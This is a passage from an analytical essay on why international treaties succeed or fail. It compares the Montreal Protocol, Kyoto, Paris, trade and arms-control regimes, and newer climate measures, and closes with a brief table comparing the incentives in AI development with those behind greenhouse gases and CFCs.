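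By January 2026, 172 parties had ratified the amendment. The United States did so in 2022, with the votes of more than 20 Republican senators, although in 1997 the Senate had unanimously warned against a treaty like Kyoto. American chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and developing countries had accepted limits of their own.

The Kigali Amendment helps separate the effect of Montreal's design from the ease of the ozone problem. Cutting HFCs does not prevent skin cancer by protecting the ozone layer, so Sunstein's figures give no country a reason to act alone. The benefit is a slower rise in temperature, which every country shares, as it would under Kyoto. Many countries have still accepted limits on the same gases, which suggests that the design matters. Kigali is only a partial test, because HFCs still come from a small industry with substitutes available, and governments already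 trusted the treaty's fund and its experts.

Most of the cuts are also still to come. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not begin until 2033, so the 172 parties joined before there was a penalty for staying out. They may have joined to avoid the future penalty, or the payments and the new markets may have been enough. Developing countries will face their steepest cuts in the 2030s and 2040s, when any government that wants to leave will have to weigh what it would save by avoiding the cuts against the loss of HFC trade with members.

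## What trade and arms control treaties show about enforcement

The Montreal Protocol did better than Kyoto even though it had milder penalties for members that missed a target. Penalties may therefore matter little, or Montreal's ban on trade with non-members may have served the same purpose. Trade and arms control treaties offer further evidence because their enforcement ranges from authorised retaliation to no checks at all.

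### Do countries comply because treaties require little?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties, because governments spend years negotiating treaties that suit them and officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to keep reassessing its advantages and disadvantages. They admit that nobody can prove this by counting cases of compliance and violation, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

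Chayes and Chayes argue that states that break a treaty seldom do so on purpose. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack money or expertise, or the change may take longer than planned. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption as required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. Chayes and Chayes also doubt that a treaty needs perfect compliance, just as most communities accept that drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit.

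Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but draw a different conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid any that they would be tempted to break. The paper compares this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She finds few and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

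A model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. The countries agree to reduce their tariffs, and if one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a number of rounds. Two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if it lasts for ever, the countries can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

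The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but countries did deliberately cheat on some demanding treaties. After the naval powers agreed in Washington in the 1920s to limit their warships, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced. Ambiguous wording or a shortage of skilled officials is unlikely to explain that.

Both schools cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. Until 1978 these rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of Chayes and Chayes credit the change to a rule that was easier to check, while Downs and his co-authors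 credit the threat of detention. Breaches became easier to detect and more expensive at the same time, so the case does not show how much each change contributed.

Each side can explain part of Kyoto's record. Greece had trouble with its inventory because it lacked capacity, and Croatia disputed its base year because the rules were ambiguous. Neither problem explains why Canada left. Chayes and Chayes would say, fairly, that the original bargain did not reflect Canada's interests, but that does not explain how other countries could have kept Canada in.

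The 36 countries that complied had generous limits, which made compliance easy. Chayes and Chayes describe a common strategy of starting with modest obligations and raising them as members gain experience. Members of the Montreal Protocol did this, and Kyoto's members tried to, but countries such as Japan could refuse a second target without penalty.

Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and domestic politics have done more to make countries cooperate than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they argue that negotiators know little about how to bring about such changes deliberately, whereas they can write penalties into a treaty.

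### The American steel tariffs of 2002

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the best-known system of penalties. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded it, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Under the WTO, created in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. If the loser neither complies nor offers compensation, the winner can impose retaliatory tariffs.

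In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on a wide range of imported steel, to last three years. WTO rules allow temporary tariffs against a damaging surge in imports, but only under certain conditions. The European Union requested talks within two days, and seven other members, including Japan, China and Brazil, also brought complaints. In final reports sent to all members on 11 July 2003, a WTO panel found that the tariffs broke the rules (WTO, 2003). The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, largely agreed on 10 November.

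The EU had already listed $2.2 billion worth of American goods that it would tax in response, starting by 15 December. The Los Angeles Times' *Steel Tariffs Are Judged Illegal* reported that the list included Florida citrus, clothing from the Carolinas and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. Bush faced re-election the following year, and Gary Hufbauer, a trade economist, told the paper that European officials had tried to match the products to Republican districts.

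On 4 December, eleven days before the deadline, Bush withdrew the tariffs and the EU dropped its threat. He said they had "achieved their purpose", and his trade representative, Robert Zoellick, called the decision independent of politics (The Washington Times, 2003). Zoellick also said that the United States was "not facing retaliation". Bush faced other pressures too. Car makers and other manufacturers in states such as Michigan were paying more for steel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met*. Their complaints might eventually have been enough, but they had been complaining for some time, so the ruling and the deadline best explain why Bush acted that week.

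The threat of retaliation shortened the breach, but the United States still got 20 months of protection without paying compensation, because WTO remedies do not normally cover past losses. Transport Topics' *Bush Lifts Tariffs on Foreign Steel* reports that the tariffs had reduced European steel exports to the United States, normally worth about $2.4 billion a year, by about 15 per cent, or roughly $360 million a year in lost sales.

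### Why retaliation suits trade better than climate

The EU could tax American oranges without taxing Brazilian ones, so the harm would have fallen mostly on the country that broke the rules. The threat was believable because European producers competing with the Americans would have gained, even though European consumers would have paid more for some goods.

No one can withhold a stable climate from a single country. In the earlier example, 100 identical countries each cut emissions by 100 units. If one country cheats and another retaliates by cutting ten units fewer, the cheat loses 10, but so does each of the 98 countries that did nothing wrong. The retaliating country also loses 10 but saves 950 in abatement costs, leaving it 940 better off. Its punishment looks exactly like free-riding, so the other countries would have good reason to suspect that it was.

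A climate treaty therefore needs a penalty from another field, and trade is the obvious choice, as the Montreal Protocol's negotiators recognised. But trade penalties depend on governments accepting someone's judgement about who broke the rules, and the WTO's difficulties show how easily that acceptance can break down.

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and refused to approve new judges. By December 2019 only one remained. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the case and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending. This in effect restores the veto that losing governments had under GATT.

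The United States used this option after President Donald Trump imposed steel and aluminium tariffs on national security grounds in 2018. A panel upheld China's complaint in December 2022, and the United States appealed the next month. The US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*, still listed it as pending in September 2025. In a parallel case brought by the EU, the American government argued in its *Integrated Executive Summary* (USTR, 2021) that WTO members had never agreed to let judges review how they protect their essential security.

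This time the EU taxed American motorcycles and whiskey within weeks, without waiting for a ruling. The United States still kept its steel tariffs on Europe for more than three years before replacing them with quotas. Governments can retaliate without a court, but the same kind of retaliation achieved much less against a government willing to accept the damage. Without a ruling, each side could also claim that its own tariffs were the lawful response. The EU, China and other members have since agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, but the United States has not joined them.

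### Two countries that could each leave

The United States and the Soviet Union had no court to enforce their arms control treaties, and they traded too little for either to gain much by threatening to cut off trade. Each side relied on watching the other and on being able to build more weapons if the other cheated. Enforcing these treaties was simpler than enforcing a climate treaty because with only two members, either country's departure would automatically end the agreement. In a treaty with 100 members, a threat by the rest to abandon it if one leaves is hard to believe.

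The early agreements required little. The 1972 interim agreement, SALT I, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, each side could have increased its total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, according to Downs and colleagues. The START treaty of 1991 went much further, cutting missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent. But the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway, so the treaty may have changed less than these figures suggest.

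Verification became stricter as arms control treaties required deeper cuts. Under the 1972 treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other by satellite and promised not to hide their weapons from the satellites. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and, for the first time, let inspectors visit each other's missile bases. Downs's model predicts something like this strengthening as treaties require more, but inspection also became possible because the Soviet government was becoming more open.

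The most serious breach involved a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles, allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced inland. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States raised the matter for years and tied progress on new agreements to resolving it. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

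Chayes and Chayes stress that the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty over the radar, because the basic bargain was safe. Their opponents can point to the threat of losing future agreements. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some US–Soviet treaties without formal enforcement provisions.

The threat that the other side will also withdraw protects a treaty only while both sides value the other's restraint more than their own freedom to act. Most of these treaties allowed a party to leave at short notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences the treaty prohibited. In 2019 it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

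New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. With no successor ready, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no binding limit on their size. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. His offer did not provide for inspections, so it relied on reciprocity alone.

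### How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has almost as many members as Kyoto. Five members may keep nuclear weapons. The rest promise not to acquire any and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count it and install seals and cameras. The agency can also request special inspections of undeclared sites.

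IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites until the Gulf War of 1991, when they discovered that Iraq, a member, had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had used suppliers in countries such as the United States and West Germany, whose governments were supposed to control such exports. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

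In 1993, Chayes and Chayes treated North Korea as a country that had yielded to pressure, because it had admitted inspectors the year before. The inspectors soon found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. When the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

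Inspections in 1992 found evidence that North Korea was violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the other members could not agree on a response strong enough to change its mind. The treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice, so North Korea, like Canada under Kyoto, could leave before its obligations became too burdensome. The consequences have been far worse for North Korea than for Canada. The United Nations has imposed increasingly severe sanctions since 2006, but North Korea has not given up its weapons.

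North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pressure has worked on some other governments that considered building nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, the United States got South Korea and Taiwan to stop work on plants for extracting plutonium. Both relied on American military protection, while Washington had no comparable leverage over North Korea. The treaty's rules were the same for all its members, so the difference lay in these countries' relations with the United States.

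### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositaries, but it expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris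 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so joining the Biological Weapons Convention required little of it. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a programme it considered valuable, and it did not. Official statements in 1985 would still have shown both countries in compliance, which is a reason to distrust high compliance figures for any treaty that relies on self-reporting.

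The Soviet government also cheated by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites could photograph it, and moving it would have made it useless. Bacteria for weapons are harder to detect because they can grow in the same equipment as bacteria for vaccines, inside an ordinary-looking building. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. It may have been right about missing cheats, but the convention still has no inspectors.

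### The measured effects of treaties

Scholars tend to write about memorable treaties, so individual cases may give a distorted picture. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to measure the average effect of treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically, then pooled the results of the 82 they considered better designed.

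Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit on average, and some were associated with harm. In these fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature linked to better results. Rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference.

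This seems to support Downs and his co-authors, but the evidence on enforcement is thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in each field that have enforcement mechanisms.

| Field | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, only two of the 33 treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and both concerned the environment. The finding that enforcement helps in these fields therefore rests on comparing two treaties with 31 others, most of them on different subjects. In trade and finance, 11 of the 20 treaties had no enforcement mechanism, yet the group as a whole did well. Members of a trade agreement can respond to a breach with their own tariffs even if the text doesn't provide for it, and they often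 gain from keeping their markets open anyway.

The method also makes it hard to compare fields. To combine studies of child labour with studies of trade, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its margin of error. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, this put different outcomes on a common scale. But a z-statistic also tends to rise with the amount of data. Trade economists often have records for thousands of pairs of countries, so some of the advantage of trade treaties may come from having more data.

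Selection bias is a larger problem, because governments choose which treaties to join. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, but the treaty is unlikely to have caused the increase. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. If such governments were already getting worse, the treaty could appear to cause harm that would have happened anyway. Trade agreements may instead look more effective than they are, because governments that have already decided to open their markets are more likely to join.

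Studies found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Hoffman infers, in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, that treaties work by spreading norms and not through their legal force. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that negotiating a treaty changes how governments see their interests. But governments might also sign when they have already decided to change, which would produce the same pattern.

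*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argues that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and still keep them complying later, when they might prefer to stop. That could be true of the European countries that met their Kyoto limits.

Governments also choose which treaties carry penalties. They may accept strong penalties only where they expect to comply, or where they want deep cooperation enough to accept the burden. If so, treaties with penalties could do better than others even if adding penalties to the others would achieve nothing. If Kyoto's negotiators had attached a heavy penalty to withdrawal, Canada might have cut its emissions or bought enough emission units to comply. Or it might have refused to ratify in 2002, as the United States had the year before.

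## How climate agreements changed after Kyoto

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments responded to Kyoto's troubles by letting each country choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it. The change allows a rough test of two explanations for Kyoto's failure. If Kyoto failed because it imposed targets from above, voluntary pledges should have done better. If it failed because enforcement was weak, as Barrett argues, voluntary pledges should have attracted more countries without making those countries do much more.

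### Did Kyoto impose its targets from above?

Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner made the best-known case for the first explanation in *Time to ditch Kyoto* (Nature, 2007). They thought negotiators had copied earlier treaties on ozone, acid rain and nuclear weapons, which dealt with simpler problems. A treaty can require a few chemical companies to stop making CFCs, but almost every business and household burns fossil fuels. They wanted the largest emitters, fewer than 20 countries, to negotiate among themselves, and governments to spend far more on energy research.

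In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), the political scientist David Victor argued that governments do not control their countries' emissions. A government can promise a tax or a building code, but total emissions also depend on economic growth and fuel prices, so a cautious government will promise only a total it expects to reach anyway. Victor proposed that a small group of countries offer policies to one another, with part of each offer conditional on what the others did.

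Joanna Depledge, a historian of the climate negotiations, argues in a 2022 article that Kyoto was not "top-down", because its targets were largely the countries' own offers, adjusted through bargaining. The spread of targets supports her, since no central formula would have given Australia a limit 8 per cent above its 1990 level and Japan one 6 per cent below. Kyoto did impose common accounting rules, a common commitment period and legally binding limits. But if governments had mostly chosen their own numbers already, Paris changed less than its supporters suggest, though it did extend targets to developing countries and drop the legal duty to meet them.

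### How the Paris Agreement works

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. A country may pledge to cut its total emissions, to emit less for each unit of economic output, or to have its emissions peak by a certain year. Every five years it must submit a new pledge, which is supposed to go further than the last. It must also adopt policies aimed at meeting its pledge, but it is not required to meet it.

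Under the Paris Agreement, countries report their emissions and their progress toward their pledges every two years. Foreign experts check the reports but may not judge whether the pledges were ambitious enough. Every five years, starting in 2023, governments compare their combined efforts with the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. This "global stocktake" does not assess individual countries. A compliance committee can ask a government why it failed to submit a pledge or a report, but the agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

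The agreement therefore relies on publicity. A government that promises little, or misses its target, risks criticism at home and from other governments. The International Court of Justice gave critics another argument in 2025, when it found that governments are not entirely free to choose what they pledge and must make a serious effort to fulfill their pledges.

Participation in the Paris Agreement is much broader than under Kyoto, where fewer than forty countries had limits. China and India now have pledges. But even the duty to submit a pledge has proved hard to enforce. According to Health Policy Watch, only 60 of the agreement's 193 parties had submitted or announced a target for 2035 by the end of September 2025. A year later, about a third of the world's countries still had not submitted one.

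### How far the pledges fall short

The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares the pledges with the agreement's goals. The October 2026 edition found that warming will exceed 1.5°C, so it measured the pledges against a path that peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table's figures come from the blog Desdemona Despair's reprint of the summary, *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

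| Cut in world emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Pledged | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Many governments are not on course to meet even these pledges. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP estimates warming by 2100 at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges. The difference between policies and pledges appears to have narrowed since the previous report, but mainly because UNEP no longer counts the American pledge.

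The outlook has still improved since 2015. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* puts the warming projected at the time of the Paris conference at 3 to 3.5°C. World emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher than the 58.4 billion that UNEP reports. That difference is several times the largest plausible estimate of Kyoto's effect, but it includes the effects of things other than the Paris Agreement, such as weaker economic growth and cheaper solar power.

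The new pledges that countries make every five years should show the agreement's own effect more directly. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its projection of warming if countries fully met their pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. But changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of this, and the American withdrawal was about to cancel another 0.1°C. UNEP concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". The projection rose to 2.6°C in 2026, which UNEP's Anne Olhoff attributed to the American withdrawal and higher estimates of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

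### An experiment with pledge and review

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea behind the Paris Agreement in their 2016 paper *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*. The game resembled their earlier ones, except that some groups also reviewed what their members had promised or done. Review led players to propose higher targets and pledge more, but it did not significantly increase their contributions.

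This result fits the theory that promises have little effect when there is no penalty for breaking them. Players in a laboratory do not face voters, courts or campaign groups, though, and a pledge that a parliament turns into law may be much harder to abandon. But the experiment isolates the effect of review, which cannot be done with the record of real emissions, and its result is a reason not to trust rising pledges as a measure of success.

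### The United States leaves again

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice under President Donald Trump. The first exit lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The Biden administration had pledged to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. Trump could have stayed in the agreement and replaced that pledge with a weaker one, or ignored it without penalty.

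Trump's decision to leave the Paris Agreement weakens the view that Kyoto's imposed targets drove the United States away. Paris had removed the two features the Senate objected to in 1997, since China made a pledge and the United States chose its own target. Those changes were not enough to keep a government that opposed climate policy itself. Barrett's explanation fits the decision better, because the United States again had little to lose by leaving. But a penalty would have had to be very large to change Trump's mind, and other governments might not have dared to impose it.

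On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 Framework Convention. The administration had already failed to submit the annual emissions inventory the Convention requires. OKdiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* gives 27 February 2027 as the date of departure. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) describes the president's power to leave without Senate approval as a legal grey area. It adds that leaving could make it harder for a later president to rejoin Paris, which is open only to members of the Convention.

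### The failed pact in Antalya

The annual climate conference met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, a month after UNEP's warning. Its Turkish and Australian leaders proposed an "Antalya pact" to guide further action. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it, and the pact failed because the conference decides by consensus.

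The participants disagree about who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text referred to a transition away from fossil fuels. It adds that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact even though they found it weak on climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of those countries. *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, in Hürriyet Daily News, cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The EU said that the text weakened earlier commitments.

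Governments did agree on 36 other items, including rules for carbon markets, and countries' existing pledges still stand. Their failure to agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain, or on the programme meant to encourage deeper cuts, is more damaging for the Paris system. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft on that programme, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Prins, Rayner and Victor had wanted smaller groups because it is hard to strengthen targets in a forum where any oil exporter can block a decision.

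Victor could also fairly object that Paris is not the system he proposed. Its pledges are mostly unconditional, so a country cannot use its own offer to get more from the others. The poor results are evidence against voluntary pledges in a forum of almost every country, but they are weaker evidence against reciprocal deals among a few.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus combined the small group with a penalty in his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*. Members of the proposed club would each keep a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide, through a tax or a permit market, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff's purpose would be to get countries to join, so it would not depend on the emissions from making each product.

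Nordhaus tested the club in a model of 15 world regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, he found no stable club that cut emissions more than minimally, much as the theory of stable coalitions predicts. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in every region. At $100, many regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

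Fewer countries join at higher carbon prices because the total cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the price. For example, a country might cut 50 million tonnes a year at a price of $25 a tonne. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and the last one costs $25, so the average is about $12.50 and the total is $625 million. If a price of $100 leads it to cut 200 million tonnes, the average is $50 and the total is $10 billion, sixteen times as much. A tariff that costs the country $2 billion a year would make it join a club with the $25 price but not one with the $100 price.

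Nordhaus's model assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate, and he wanted governments to change trade law to prohibit retaliation. That would be hard now that the WTO's Appellate Body has no judges. Some countries would also have to start the club while it is still small, when the tariff greatly reduces their trade. Nobody has yet tried a general tariff of this kind.

### The EU's border charge

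The nearest thing in practice is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began applying charges to imports on 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price that follows the EU's carbon market.

If making a tonne of imported steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne, the importer will owe €160 once the charge applies in full. If the producer has already paid a carbon price of €30 a tonne at home, the importer will owe €100. The charge starts much lower because European factories still receive most of their permits free, and it rises as the EU withdraws those free permits by 2034.

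The EU designed the charge mainly to stop leakage. It also gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. But this incentive is much weaker than the one Nordhaus's tariff would create. The charge affects only a few industries, and a country that exports little steel or cement to Europe can ignore it. A steel producer with both clean and dirty factories can also send steel from the clean ones to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting any emissions.

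Some governments have moved in the direction the EU hoped for. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, but it had been planning a wider market for years, so the EU's charge was only part of the reason. Britain plans its own border charge from 2027. Russia filed a complaint against the EU's charge at the WTO, and India has repeatedly called it unfair.

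Many developing countries criticised the charge again in Antalya, arguing that it makes poorer exporters pay for a problem that rich countries mostly caused. The Montreal Protocol's members answered a similar complaint by paying developing countries' compliance costs, which made the trade ban easier to defend. The EU has not offered exporters anything comparable.

### The stalled charge on shipping

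Shipping produces nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, much of it on the high seas, outside any country's territory. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft plan, the Net-Zero Framework. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the framework would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions.

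The plan sets two limits on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses, one stricter than the other, and both tighten between 2028 and 2035. Ships would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would fund rewards for cleaner ships and help for developing countries.

This design avoids several of Kyoto's weaknesses. Ports can inspect and detain ships under any flag, as they did with oil tankers, so an owner could not escape the charge by registering in a country that opposed it. IMO rules of this type also take effect without each country ratifying them, unless a large enough group objects. Opponents therefore had a strong reason to stop the plan before it was adopted.

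They have done so twice. The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* reports that Trump threatened sanctions against countries that supported the plan at the meeting in October 2025. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. They met again in London, but the talks ended without a deal on 4 December 2026, with the United States and Saudi Arabia still opposed. Most countries supported the core of the plan, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

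Members approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text would replace the two limits with a single one, which would split in two at an unspecified date. Ships would not have to comply before 2030. Shipping companies could comply by investing in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return on the investment. A company might then profit from exceeding its limit. If it would have made the investment anyway, the rule would repeat the additionality problem of Kyoto's offsets.

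Barrett and Nordhaus treat trade threats as a way to sustain an agreement, but the shipping talks show that a powerful country can also use them to prevent one. Nordhaus's club would face this danger from the start, because the countries most able to resist its tariff are also large markets for its members' exports.

### How much did cheaper clean energy do?

Cheaper clean energy may explain more of the recent progress than any of these agreements. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports UNEP's finding that renewable energy has boomed since Paris and that coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than forecasters projected.

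A government that can get cheaper electricity from solar panels than from coal has no reason to free-ride, because the panels save money even if no other country builds them. In the simple model of climate treaties, lower costs increase the cuts each country makes alone, but not the number of countries that will join. This could explain why emissions have grown more slowly since 2015 even though pledges remained weak and nobody enforced them.

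Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market for solar panels accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in their cost since 1980. Germany's subsidies were among the most important of these policies. Germany first guaranteed payments for renewable power by law in 1990, before any climate treaty, but it passed a much more generous law in 2000, after accepting a Kyoto target. The treaty may therefore have helped to make solar power cheap, though Germany also had a strong environmental movement and wanted to build a new industry.

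The evidence here supports Prins and Rayner, who wanted governments to concentrate on technology, although subsidies for buyers seem to have mattered more than the research spending they emphasised. But cheap solar power has not yet reduced world emissions. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that fossil-fuel emissions rose again in 2025, by between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent. Clean steel, cement and shipping fuel still cost more than the polluting versions, so their producers have little reason to change unless governments make them pay.

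## How the incentives in AI development compare with climate

A company that delays a powerful AI model gives up sales and perhaps its lead, while everyone shares whatever safety the delay brings. A government that closes a coal plant faces a similar choice. But the AI company may also fear what a rival would do with the lead, which makes restraint harder than in climate policy. Restraint is easier in another respect, because the company may be among the first victims if it loses control of its own model.

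### Greenhouse gases, CFCs and AI models

| | Greenhouse gases | CFCs | Most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Everyone, mostly decades later | Everyone, mostly decades later | Possibly everyone, perhaps within years, and sometimes the developer first |
| Gain from going on | Cheap energy | Sales, until substitutes arrive | Sales, and perhaps power over rivals |
| Capable actors | Almost every country | About 15 manufacturers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
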